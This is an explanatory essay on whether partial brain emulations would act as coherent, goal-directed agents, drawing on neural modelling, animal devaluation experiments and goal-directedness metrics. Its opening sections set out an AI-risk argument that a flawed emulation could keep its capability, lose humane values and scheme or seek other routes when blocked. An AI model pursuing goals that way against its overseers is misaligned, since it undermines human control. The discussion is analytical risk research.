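# Would partial brain emulations act as coherent, goal-directed agents?

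## What is in dispute and what counts as a goal-directed agent

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain or any other mammal brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea its present form. Since then, research groups have mapped and modelled the nervous systems of worms and flies in growing detail. A project that aims at a human emulation will for a long time have only a partial emulation, a model that is built from brain data but omits or misestimates much of what a whole brain emulation would need.

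People disagree about what a partial brain emulation would do when switched on. Some writers on AI risk think it could be a capable agent with distorted motives, more dangerous than either a crude model or a faithful one. Others expect no activity, something like a seizure, or noise. The dispute is over whether agency survives poor copying. Whether the copied person's values survive is a separate question, because a system could easily keep the agency and lose the values.

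### What "partial" can mean

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

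Fidelity is how closely a model matches the brain. A model can do well on one dimension of fidelity and badly on another, and Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on the seven below. In their list, a connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Plasticity is lasting change in connections or cells, through which a brain learns. A neuromodulator is a chemical, such as dopamine, that changes how whole populations of neurons respond.

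| Dimension | Crude end | Detailed end |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or invented connections | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | The whole brain and the nerves of the body |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Connections that grow and disappear |
| Neuron model | Simple units, as in artificial networks | Cells divided into compartments |
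| Neuromodulation | None | Several systems that interact, with feedback |
| Timing | No representation of time | Microseconds |

Each row also has steps in between. For the neuron model, a common middle step is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold.

The term "middling fidelity" therefore does not specify a particular kind of model. By 2025 researchers had run simulations that approached the human brain in size, but these used simplified cells and had no human connectome to draw on. Others had modeled the entire fruit fly brain from a real connectome and correctly predicted neural responses in circuits for feeding and grooming. Both kinds of model mostly left out neuromodulation, but they differ enough in scale and wiring that there is little reason to expect them to fail in the same way. None of the models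 that Zanichelli and colleagues rated scored highly on every dimension.

What a project can copy also depends on what it can measure. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, a summary of a 2026 review, achievable fidelity depends on the resolution, completeness and updatability of the measurements, not only on the number of neurons. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, treat fidelity as a set of trade-offs guided by functional tests. That approach seems right here too, because a figure such as "60 per cent faithful" would mean very little until somebody specified what the percentage measured and what the model could do at that level of fidelity.

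### The danger argument

A faithful emulation of a decent person would presumably start out with that person's values, and it might also think very fast and find ways to improve itself. Some writers on AI risk think such a mind could help humanity through the arrival of other, less trustworthy AI, yet they oppose most research towards it. They think the research does more harm than good from early on until the emulation is nearly complete. One version of this view says the research is harmful when between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems have been solved, though the figures are illustrative rather than an estimate.

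The argument has roughly four premises.

1. Progress comes piecemeal. Scanning, cell modelling and knowledge of learning rules advance at different speeds, and some features of the brain are far harder to get at than others, so partial emulations will exist long before complete ones.
2. Capability survives partial copying. Some of these incomplete systems would keep enough of what makes brains effective to be powerful.
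3. Humane motivation is more fragile. It depends on many features of the brain at once, and a project will probably still have several of them wrong when its model starts to work.
4. Other people will use the results. Methods and findings leak, and AI developers want usefulness more than humanness (they can also train a faulty model until it performs).

Proponents rely heavily on the gap between the second premise and the third. They think effectiveness and humanness are unlikely to be so tightly coupled that a project must produce either nothing useful or a person. That is plausible, but loose coupling alone does not determine which of the two fails first, and a system that lost its competence along with its decency would not be much of a threat. The dispute here is over a strong form of the second premise, that both capability and organised goal pursuit survive the loss of fidelity.

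Partial emulations could be dangerous even if the strong form of the claim is false. Proponents use "partial emulation" broadly enough to include a very accurate model of a single neuron, which nobody would call an agent. Their worry there is that someone else will build the component, or the method behind it, into an AI system that gets its goals from elsewhere. An older version of this worry concerned "neuromorphic" AI, systems inspired by brains but with neither a human upbringing nor human emotions. Evidence that partial emulations break down when run would not remove the worry about reuse, but it would count heavily against the strong form, in which the flawed copy itself schemes. Proponents already accept that deleting some kinds of cell or circuit would often do serious damage, though they think it might sometimes leave a somewhat functioning mind.

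### The expectation that it would break

The contrary view comes from a less formal source, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong titled *How good an emulation is required?* The opening post began with the computing power needed to emulate an old games console accurately, and suggested that brains may likewise exploit odd timing and chemical interactions. The poster's questions presuppose a mind that mostly works. One is whether a single faithful emulation is better than ten with occasional glitches, such as no longer enjoying music in the same way. The other is how free of glitches an emulation should be before anyone lets it operate heavy machinery.

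One commenter doubted that there would be many such minds. They argued that if every interaction between simulated neurons has a small but significant error, the errors compound very quickly, and within minutes or seconds the emulation's thinking is plainly not that of a human, if the system is stable at all. If the model is good enough for negative feedback in the brain to suppress each local error before it spreads, the emulation is in effect indistinguishable from the original. A borderline case would need errors that build up very slowly, and strong feedback might rule out even that. The commenter said they had taken only one introductory neuroscience course and asked to hear from someone who knew better, so the dichotomy is a conjecture. It is still useful because researchers can test it by putting errors into a working network and seeing whether they grow.

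Other participants were less sure that there is no middle ground. One suggested that a lossy emulation might act like a person with slightly altered brain chemistry, since people can function while tired or drunk. Another replied that alcohol shifts the levels of signals the brain already uses, while a fault in an emulation could distort the rules by which it processes information. In a later debate over emulation research, one participant thought that random noise added to every neuron's firing might cancel out. Another replied that real emulations would instead miss or distort whole classes of neural dynamics, and that such errors push in a consistent direction and accumulate.

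The dichotomy also conflates two ways errors can compound. In the first, the emulation drifts away from what the original person would have thought next but is still thinking, just as a weather model started from slightly wrong data soon disagrees with the actual weather but still produces recognisable fronts and storms. This drift would destroy the emulation's claim to be a particular person without affecting its agency. In the second, errors carry the network out of the range of working brain states. The commenter's "distinguishable within minutes" covers both, but only the second supports the prediction of breakdown.

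Bradley and Saad's (2025) moral philosophy paper, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describes a hypothetical human brain emulation named Emma. In 2080, a company that has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys scans thousands of volunteers and sets many of Emma's parameters to averages across them. Emma's processing is at first highly dysfunctional and has little coherence, and Bradley and Saad think it would be a stretch to credit her with any beliefs or desires at this stage. The engineers adjust the connectome and other parameters by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, Emma reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, with fragments of thought and feeling, but does no appreciable useful work. After about another million years of tuning, her cognition becomes consistent and coherent, and only then does she meet the benchmarks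 that call for safety testing.

Bradley and Saad use Emma's story in an argument about mistreatment, and they say it is not a prediction of how a typical emulation would fare. In the story, Emma becomes an agent late, through tuning. The story has no weight as evidence, but it shows that a reader can accept the danger argument's conclusion about late-stage emulations while rejecting the idea that a rough copy would scheme from the start.

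### Five possible outcomes

Much of the dispute is hard to settle because "works" and "breaks" are vague. Five outcomes cover the range the two sides have in mind.

- Silent: activity dies out or never gets going, and the system does nothing whatever the input.
- Seizure-like: firing runs away or becomes excessively synchronous, so that it carries little information. There may be plenty of output, but it has hardly anything to do with the situation.
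- Incoherent: activity stays within a normal range and responds to input, but the system's actions do not keep pointing the same way from one moment or one occasion to the next. Emma's dream-like stage belongs here.
- Reflexive: situations reliably call up fitting responses, but the responses do not depend on what they will bring about. Ingrained habits count as reflexive in this sense, however elaborate they are.
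- Goal-directed: behaviour depends on what an action will bring about and on how much the system currently wants that outcome.

One emulation could fall under several of these headings. It might be goal-directed for a minute but incoherent over an hour, or reflexive in feeding and silent in everything else. An observer can recognise silence and seizure from neural activity alone, but distinguishing reflexive, incoherent and goal-directed emulations takes behavioural tests. People who fear a badly motivated emulation mostly fear that it would look for another way to act when someone blocked the first. A reflexive system would not do this, though if it controlled machinery it could still do harm, as any faulty controller can.

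### Testing for goals by spoiling the reward

Psychologists who study animals met this problem long ago. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects and wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. As long as the food keeps arriving, the rat behaves the same way in both cases.

*Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* gives the two classic criteria for goal-directed action: it must depend on the current value of the goal and on the causal link between the action and its outcome. To test whether the action depends on the causal link, experimenters start delivering the food whether or not the animal presses the lever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how an animal that has kept track of what its pressing achieves then presses less.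 To test whether the action depends on the goal's value, experimenters make the reward less desirable, a procedure known as outcome devaluation.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the first devaluation experiment of the kind relevant here. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then repeatedly let one group eat pellets and made the rats ill with an injection of lithium chloride, until they came to dislike the pellets. A comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced nothing, and those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

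The test withholds pellets because a rat with no idea of consequences could otherwise learn during the test to press less, since pressing would now lead to something nasty. Without pellets, a drop in pressing has to come from combining two things the rat learned separately, that the lever yields pellets and that pellets are now bad. A common modern version, described in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, uses two actions and two foods. The rat eats its fill of one food for an hour, then has ten minutes with both actions available and neither rewarded. An animal guided by outcomes cuts back on the action that earned that food, whereas general listlessness would reduce both actions. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, show why the test needs two actions. They still learned to press for food, if more slowly,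 but after devaluation they cut back on both levers alike.

Normal animals can also fail tests of goal-directed behaviour. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* reviews studies in which moderately trained rats adjust their behaviour when experimenters devalue the outcome, but overtrained rats do not. "Goal-directed" therefore describes a piece of behaviour at a given time, and one failure does not show that an animal has no goals.

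Passing one test also doesn't settle whether an agent is goal-directed. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained sixteen thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a hanging chain for water. Half the rats learned the two steps in the opposite order. The rats then had one session in which the routine earned sucrose solution instead. Both groups worked at similar rates in that session (5.8 first steps and 6.9 last steps a minute in one group, 5.5 and 6.5 in the other). Eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately afterward. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the last step reliably less than the delayed group, but they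 performed the first step just as often.

In a second experiment, every rat fell ill straight after the sucrose, and half of them then tasted sucrose again before the test. Those rats did cut back on the first step. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to the reward respond to Pavlovian conditioning, while earlier actions follow the value the animal has learned by experiencing the outcome directly. A quick change in behaviour next to the reward may therefore be closer to a reflex than a plan. A rat may also fail to cut back on the first step merely because it has not yet found out that it no longer likes sucrose.

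Running the test on a partial emulation requires a virtual body or a substitute for one, because an experimenter cannot sate a model that has no hunger. But emulations have one large advantage over rats, which is that the experimenter can save the emulation's state, run it once with the outcome spoiled and once without, and compare two systems that started out identical.

### Putting numbers on goals and coherence

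Devaluation tests give something close to a yes-or-no answer for each action. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of degree. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does. The measure compares how well two hypotheses predict the system's actions: that it pursues a stated goal with some degree of skill, and that it chooses at random.

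In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The goal-seeking hypothesis gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected value), where β is skill, set to the value that best fits the mouse's behaviour. Here β is the natural logarithm of 2, which makes the predicted chance of a correct move 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Under random choice it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

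A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues want to capture how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0, so an emulation stuck on one behaviour would get no credit for regularity alone. But the same mouse scores the full 0.69 if the goal is being on the left. Investigators therefore have to choose the candidate goals before seeing the behaviour, since choosing them afterwards can make almost anything look purposeful. The measure also cannot replace devaluation, because a mouse with a fixed reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would score as well as one that wanted the cheese.

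A low score is harder to interpret, because the system may have no goal, or it may have one and lack the ability to reach it. Either is possible with a poor copy of a brain. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for behavioural measures generally in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, and respond by examining a model's internal activity as well. They had a language model steer through grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. Its moves got worse as the grids grew and the walls multiplied, but mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference. The model picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers could decode a rough map from its internal activity, showing its own position and the goal's, and its moves broadly fitted that map. An agent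 that moves steadily towards where it wrongly takes the goal to be is still goal-directed. The same approach should be possible with an emulation, since every variable in it can be inspected, provided that someone can work out how to decode the map.

Coherence, the degree to which a system's actions and errors keep pointing the same way, needs a separate measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard piece of statistics:

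error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average answer lies from the target, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. A marksman who always misses by 10 in the same direction has a squared error of 100, all of it bias. Another whose shots centre on the target but scatter with a variance of 100 has the same average squared error, all of it variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, so the first marksman is coherent and scores 0, while the second is incoherent and scores 1. A badly motivated agent of the sort described in the danger argument would make errors that are mostly bias.

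Their results for ordinary AI models offer a baseline. They sampled at least thirty answers to most questions and found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. These models were undamaged, so a partial emulation that became less coherent over a long task would not, for that reason alone, differ in kind from AI systems already in use.

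The ratio can also mislead. A silent emulation gives the same null response every time, so its variance is zero and it scores as perfectly coherent. A program restarted from an identical state with identical random numbers will also repeat itself exactly, so the experimenter has to vary the noise or the starting conditions. Bias has to be measured against a target. If the target is what the original person would have done, bias tracks whether the person survives. An experimenter who wants to learn about agency has to use success at some task as the target.

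Scatter is also less reassuring than it looks, because averaging reduces it. If 25 independent runs each have a variance of 100, their mean has a variance of 4, while a bias of 10 stays at 10 regardless of the number of runs. Hägele and colleagues found that pooling a model's answers reduced its incoherence. The owner of an erratic emulation could likewise pool answers from several copies, but pooling could not correct irreversible actions the copies had already taken.

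## Keeping brain activity between silence and seizure

A neuron in the cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, gets most of its input from other neurons in the cortex. Excitatory inputs push it towards firing and inhibitory inputs hold it back. When the neuron fires, the effect spreads through its neighbours and some of it returns to the neuron. Activity has to keep circulating through these loops without fading away or growing until the cells fire as fast as they can. If either happens, the system has no behaviour for a devaluation test to examine.

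In a working brain, the inputs that raise activity and those that lower it nearly cancel, which neuroscientists call excitation-inhibition balance. The forecast that a partial emulation would seize or fall silent depends largely on how easily copying errors could upset this balance.

### How a small error becomes a large one

The simplest model treats the whole network as one population with a single average firing rate. Input from outside causes some firing, and a fraction w of all firing comes back round the loop as more firing:

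rate = input + w × rate, which gives rate = input / (1 − w)

Here w is net feedback, the returning excitation minus the returning inhibition. With w = 0.9, an input that adds one spike per second on the first pass adds 0.9 on the next, then 0.81, and so on. These add up to 10 spikes per second, so the network amplifies its input tenfold.

Suppose w is the difference between two large quantities, excitation of 10 and inhibition of 9.1. If a copy overestimates excitation by 2 per cent, excitation becomes 10.2 and w becomes 1.1. Each pass round the loop then returns more activity than went in, and after 50 passes a small disturbance has grown about 117-fold. The formula no longer applies, and would give an impossible rate of −10. Real neurons need a couple of milliseconds of rest after each spike, so activity would reach a ceiling instead of growing forever, but the result would still be seizure-like.

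Underestimating excitation instead makes the network sluggish. A 2 per cent error lowers w to 0.7 and the gain from 10 to about 3.3, while a 10 per cent error lowers the gain to about 0.9. Since neurons fire only when their input crosses a threshold, a signal that used to activate the whole circuit might then fail to activate any of it.

This example is alarming partly because it assumes that the 2 per cent error is in the average strength of all the excitatory connections and that the network sits close to w = 1. Errors that vary at random from one synapse to the next would mostly cancel. With excitation of 10 and inhibition of 12, w is −2, and the same error moves the gain only from 0.33 to 0.36. So whether brains are this fragile depends on how close to w = 1 they operate, and on whether anything corrects them when they drift closer.

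### A fly brain that would not settle

Huang, Wang and colleagues ran into the problem when they built one of the first brain-wide models from images of individual neurons, described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019). They used images of 22,835 fruit fly neurons, each from a different fly, which is between 15 and 23 per cent of the number in a fly's brain. After they dropped cells with no apparent partners, the model had 20,089 neurons and 1,044,020 synapses, with each model synapse representing all the contacts between a pair of cells.

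The model was a partial emulation by almost any standard, since software had inferred its wiring and nobody had traced it synapse by synapse. The software predicted which branches of each neuron send signals and which receive them, and got 91.3 per cent of the branch endings right in a test set. It then counted two neurons as connected if their branches came close together often enough. In a well-mapped test circuit, this method found 71 per cent of the connections and wrongly connected 5.8 per cent of the unconnected pairs.

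Each cell was a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a little random noise. The noise alone made a cell fire about once in four minutes, so any busier activity had to come from the network. The researchers then varied the scaling of inhibitory synapses relative to excitatory ones, using ratios from 0.1 to 100. When they scaled both equally, the average firing rate across the brain rose to nearly 100 spikes per second within one second. Stronger inhibition lowered the firing rate and delayed seizure-like activity, but this activity still began at every setting and never stopped.

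Making inhibition a hundred times stronger did not quiet the network, and Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons, both to do with wiring. Some excitatory neurons received very little inhibition, so multiplying it made little difference to them. Inhibitory neurons received a lot of inhibition from one another, so strengthening it also held them back from quieting the network.

Short-term depression, a temporary weakening of a synapse through use, worked better. Each spike uses up some of the chemical transmitter that is ready for release, and the stock takes time to recover. Suppose that a spike uses half the stock and that the recovery time constant is 600 milliseconds. At one spike per second, the synapse recovers to about 90 per cent of full strength before the next spike. At 100 spikes per second, it recovers to only about 3 per cent. Depression therefore weakens synapses strongly when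 the network is very active, with little effect when it is quiet.

With depression in every synapse and inhibition scaled up tenfold, the model spent at most half of each ten-second run in the seizure-like state, provided that the recovery time constant was above 125 milliseconds. Episodes now generally ended within a few seconds. Huang and colleagues also made a scrambled copy that kept the strength and sender of every connection but chose its target at random. Depression did not stabilise this copy, even with a time constant of 1,000 milliseconds. So something in the original wiring helped to keep the brain stable, even though a program had inferred that wiring with many mistakes, but it had no effect until the modellers added depression, which no wiring diagram shows.

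It is less clear how far this applies to emulations in general. Huang and colleagues counted activity as seizure-like once the average rate rose above one spike per second, a low threshold that includes much milder states than the 100 per second of the first run. "Stabilised" also overstates the result, since the network may still be hyperactive half the time. And the model may have been too excitable because it wrongly treats all glutamate as excitatory. Glutamate mostly is excitatory in mammals, but flies also have glutamate receptors that inhibit. Presumed glutamate cells made up 5,998 of the 9,363 neurons that the model counted as excitatory, so if many of their connections actually inhibit, a large part of the network had the wrong sign. By contrast, a later model of the whole fly brain is silent until it is stimulated.

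### What keeps cortex models in a realistic range

Many of the most detailed models of mammalian cortex descend from one that the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research programme, published in 2015. It reproduces about 31,000 neurons from the part of a young rat's cortex that handles touch. For most of the model's 1,941 types of connection, nobody had measured the synaptic strength. Where measurements existed, the simulated responses were too weak, and the team concluded that the published strengths were too low by a factor of about three for excitatory connections and two for inhibitory ones. They raised both and extended the corrected values to the types with no data. These errors are much larger than the 2 per cent in the feedback example, and all were underestimates.

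Even with corrected strengths, the model's behaviour also depended on the concentration of calcium in the fluid around the cells, which helps synapses release transmitter. Brain slices in a dish usually sit in fluid with about 2 millimoles of calcium per litre, roughly twice the level in a living brain. At the dish level, the simulated tissue produced waves of synchronised bursts about once a second. At 1 millimole per litre, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly and out of step, much as they do in an awake animal. The team then recorded from slices of real cortex at both levels and saw the same switch, so the model had correctly predicted that tissue would burst at the unnaturally high calcium level.

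*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, a later study of the same circuit, explains the mechanism. Excitatory synapses are more sensitive to calcium than inhibitory ones, so raising calcium levels tips the balance towards excitation. The circuit switches abruptly just above 1.25 millimolar, though versions built from five different animals switched at slightly different levels, between 1.23 and 1.31. The modellers got their most lifelike activity at 1.25, just below the transition, which bears on how close to it brains operate.

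At the calcium level used in dish experiments, a pulse in as few as four of the fibres entering the cortex set off an all-or-nothing wave across the simulated tissue. Near the level in a living brain, the response stayed local and grew with the size of the stimulus. An agent needs something like this graded response, because a brain that responds to every touch with the same wave cannot tell one touch from another.

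Calcium was not the only setting. The modellers also had to inject a steady current into every cell, close to the amount that would make it fire by itself, and *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* explains the current partly as a substitute for missing neuromodulators. At lifelike calcium but with too little current, the tissue stayed silent until something stimulated it. Later groups have followed the same recipe:

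- *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* describes a rebuilt version of the rat circuit in different software. When the researchers lowered calcium from 2.0 to 1.2 and cut transmitter release to match, the network again went from synchronous to asynchronous firing.
- For *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles*, a model of the thalamus (the relay station through which most sensory signals reach the cortex), researchers tried different combinations of input rates until cells of every type fired without synchrony. They settled on 25 spikes per second from the senses and 4 from the cortex.
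- A model of 163,528 rat neurons in *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* used an injected current at about 95 per cent of each cell's firing threshold. Its builders adjusted this current and the calcium setting until the network resembled living tissue.

These teams adjusted a few parameters that affect the whole network until its activity resembled that of awake cortex, without having to correct millions of synapses one at a time. Such adjustments only work if the model's parts are already good, though, and the rat circuit was based on years of measurements. The modellers also knew what activity in awake cortex looks like, which is general knowledge about the species and doesn't require recordings from the particular animal.

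Tuning has since become much faster. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute in Seattle, published a large model of the mouse's primary visual cortex. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of that generation needed extremely slow adjustment by hand to keep their activity realistic, and presents a successor from the same institute. The new model has about 67,000 neurons of 19 types and some 24 million connections. The researchers took connection statistics from electron microscopy and synaptic strengths from recordings of connected pairs of cells. They then trained the model with the kind of algorithm used to train artificial neural networks, adjusting the connections within the cortex and the background input until firing rates and a few other statistics matched recordings from live mice. The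 training took about six and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

The untrained network is probably the best evidence that an imperfect copy need not seize. With the newer data, the model was stable from the start, though most of its cells fired too little. The similarity between its spontaneous firing rates and the recorded ones had a median score of 0.21 before training and 0.80 after. After training on half-second clips of drifting stripes, the model stayed stable for two-second clips, and its responses to photographs of natural scenes were much closer to the recordings than before training.

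Ito and colleagues also trained ten copies without requiring synaptic strengths to follow the measured distributions. These copies were stable too and matched the recorded activity about as closely, but their wiring followed different rules. So stable, lifelike firing rates are easier to get than a faithful copy. That favours the danger argument, since a project could reach a working level of activity without having copied the brain correctly. However, the model here is a patch of visual cortex that responds to pictures and has no goals.

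*CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulation software for supercomputers, lists much larger simulations. One is a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Another is a model on the scale of the human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The number of neurons does not appear in the feedback formula, so a network of 86 billion cells can seize or fall silent as easily as a small one.

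### One faulty copy of a gene

Ito and colleagues also silenced small groups of inhibitory neurons in their trained model, each about 1 per cent of all the cells. When they silenced the inhibitory neurons with the strongest outgoing connections, firing rose across most of the network and cells became less selective about what they responded to. When they silenced those with the weakest outgoing connections, some excitatory populations fired less, probably because the silenced cells mostly target other inhibitory cells, which then become more active. An emulation that got a small class of inhibitory neurons wrong could therefore have too much activity or too little.

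Something similar happens in people. Dravet syndrome is a severe epilepsy that begins in the first year of life, often with a long seizure during a fever. Most children with it have one faulty copy of SCN1A, the gene for a sodium channel that neurons use to fire. The other copy works normally, so the brain makes roughly half the usual amount of the channel.

A shortage of this sodium channel makes the brain more excitable, even though sodium channels help neurons to fire, because inhibitory neurons depend on this one much more than excitatory neurons do. In mice with one faulty copy of its gene, researchers found much weaker sodium currents in inhibitory cells of the hippocampus and nearly normal currents in excitatory cells. Mice that have the fault only in inhibitory cells also develop seizures. Halving one component in one class of cell is enough to push a brain towards seizure, even when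 every connection has grown in roughly the right place.

Even so, children with Dravet syndrome do not seize continuously. Most have intellectual disabilities and many have trouble walking, but between seizures they play, ask for things and get round obstacles to reach what they want. An emulation with a comparable fault would more likely be an agent with epilepsy than a system in constant seizure. It would probably still do worse than the children, because a child's brain develops with the fault from the beginning and has all its other ways of compensating, while an emulation might have few of them.

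### Balance without fine tuning

In 1996 the theorists Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed that a network can balance excitation and inhibition by itself. Balance therefore doesn't require exact preset amounts, such as 10 units of excitation to 9.1 of inhibition, which would be hard for any brain to set.

Suppose that each neuron has about a thousand active excitatory inputs, and that about thirty arriving together are enough to make it fire. Total excitation is then about thirty times what is required, so the neuron would fire at its maximum rate unless inhibition cancelled nearly all of it. The network maintains this balance without outside tuning, because when excitatory cells fire more, they drive the inhibitory cells harder, and inhibition rises until it almost matches excitation again. The remaining moment-to-moment fluctuations make the neurons fire irregularly, as they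 do in living cortex.

The single-population formula misses this because it ties inhibition to excitation in a fixed proportion. Give the inhibitory cells a firing rate of their own and the arithmetic changes. Let E and I be the average rates of the excitatory and inhibitory cells. Balance requires that the total input to each population comes out near zero. With strengths chosen for illustration, and an outside input that is twice as strong for the excitatory cells, the two conditions are:

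- input to excitatory cells: 2 + E − 1.5 × I = 0
- input to inhibitory cells: 1 + E − I = 0

The solution is E = 1 and I = 2. If the connections among excitatory cells are 2 per cent too strong, the first condition becomes 2 + 1.02 × E − 1.5 × I = 0, and the solution moves to about E = 1.04 and I = 2.04. An error that sent the earlier network into runaway activity changes the excitatory rate here by 4 per cent. Some much bigger errors affect E even less. If every inhibitory connection had only half its proper strength, the inhibitory cells would fire twice as fast and E would not change.

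Other errors are more dangerous. If only the connections from inhibitory to excitatory cells are weakened, by 20 per cent, E rises from 1 to 4. If they are weakened by a third, the first condition becomes 2 + E − I = 0, which contradicts the second, so no balanced state exists and activity grows uncontrollably. In this theory, connection strengths therefore need only fall within a range, but a copy can still miss that range if its estimates for one kind of connection are consistently too high or too low. Inhibition also has to act quickly enough, or the network oscillates.

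This may help explain why Dravet syndrome is so damaging. The network compensates for errors when its inhibitory cells fire faster, and the loss of sodium channels limits how fast those cells can fire. The theory is less helpful for explaining Huang and colleagues' fly model, because it assumes strong outside input, which that model lacked, and a similar mix of excitation and inhibition for each cell of a given type. That mix varied widely from cell to cell in the reconstructed fly brain and much less in the scrambled copy, yet the scrambled copy was less stable.

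Brains also correct themselves more slowly through homeostatic plasticity, in which neurons adjust their connections or excitability to return their activity towards its usual level. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues demonstrated this in rat cortex neurons grown in a dish. When they blocked inhibition, firing rose sharply, but over the next two days the excitatory synapses weakened and firing returned close to normal. When they blocked firing instead, the synapses grew stronger. The synapses' strengths changed by roughly the same factor, which would preserve much of the pattern that learning had produced.

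A mechanism of this kind can correct an error without identifying its cause. In the first example, a copy had excitation of 10.2 where it should have had 10. A rule that lowers every excitatory strength by 0.1 per cent whenever the network is too active would remove that error in about twenty steps, whether it came from a misjudged synapse or a missing cell type. But the rule needs a sensible target rate, and it is far too slow to stop a seizure that builds within a second. Something faster has to keep the network stable in the meantime, especially if the emulation can learn, because learning rules that strengthen active connections are another source of runaway activity.

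### Which regulators a copy would have

Different regulators come from different kinds of data, so a project could easily have some and lack others.

| Regulator | How fast it acts | What a project needs to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory feedback | Milliseconds | Wiring, and which connections inhibit |
| Short-term depression | Tenths of a second to seconds | Recordings from each type of synapse |
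| Neuromodulators | Seconds to hours | Their sources, receptors and triggers, or a constant substitute |
| Calcium and other ions | Seconds to hours, as in falling asleep | One or two settings for the whole network |
| Homeostatic plasticity | Hours to days | A target rate for each cell type and a rule for reaching it |

A connectome contains the inhibitory neurons, which makes inhibitory feedback look like the easiest to include. But electron microscopy, the usual method of mapping wiring, reveals very little about which transmitter a neuron releases or which receptors it acts on, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. A project could therefore have a complete wiring diagram and still make the mistake that Huang and colleagues may have made with glutamate. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve its synapses, also preserves molecular labels that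 could identify the transmitters and receptors.

Short-term depression does not appear in a wiring diagram either, although modellers can add it with one equation and borrow typical values from other animals. Neuromodulators are harder to add. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large-scale recordings of them are still sparse, and the cortex modellers used a constant current instead. A constant current can keep a network in one state, but a living brain changes state all the time. As an animal falls asleep, calcium around the cells rises to between 1.2 and 1.3 millimoles per litre, the range in which the rat circuit changed its behaviour. An emulation tuned for quiet wakefulness might fall silent when it should be drowsy, or have a seizure when something startles it.

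Homeostatic plasticity may be the least important component to include, because engineers can do its job from outside. They can run the emulation until it seizes, scale down the excitatory connections, restore the saved state and try again, repeatedly. Ito and colleagues trained their model with a refined version of this method, using typical firing rates for each cell type as targets. A project could take those rates from other individuals. The argument that a partial emulation would be harmless because it would break down describes the first run fairly well, but it doesn't account for engineers fixing the model afterwards.

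This kind of repair is less certain to work for a whole brain. The visual cortex model only had to stay stable for a couple of seconds while it was shown pictures, and its activity didn't affect its later input. In an emulation with a body, each action changes the next input. This adds a feedback loop to those already in the brain, and nobody can set the gain of that loop by adjusting a patch of cortex in isolation. Tuning errors too small to notice in two seconds could also grow over hours of running.

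## When errors in wiring and parameters cancel and when they compound

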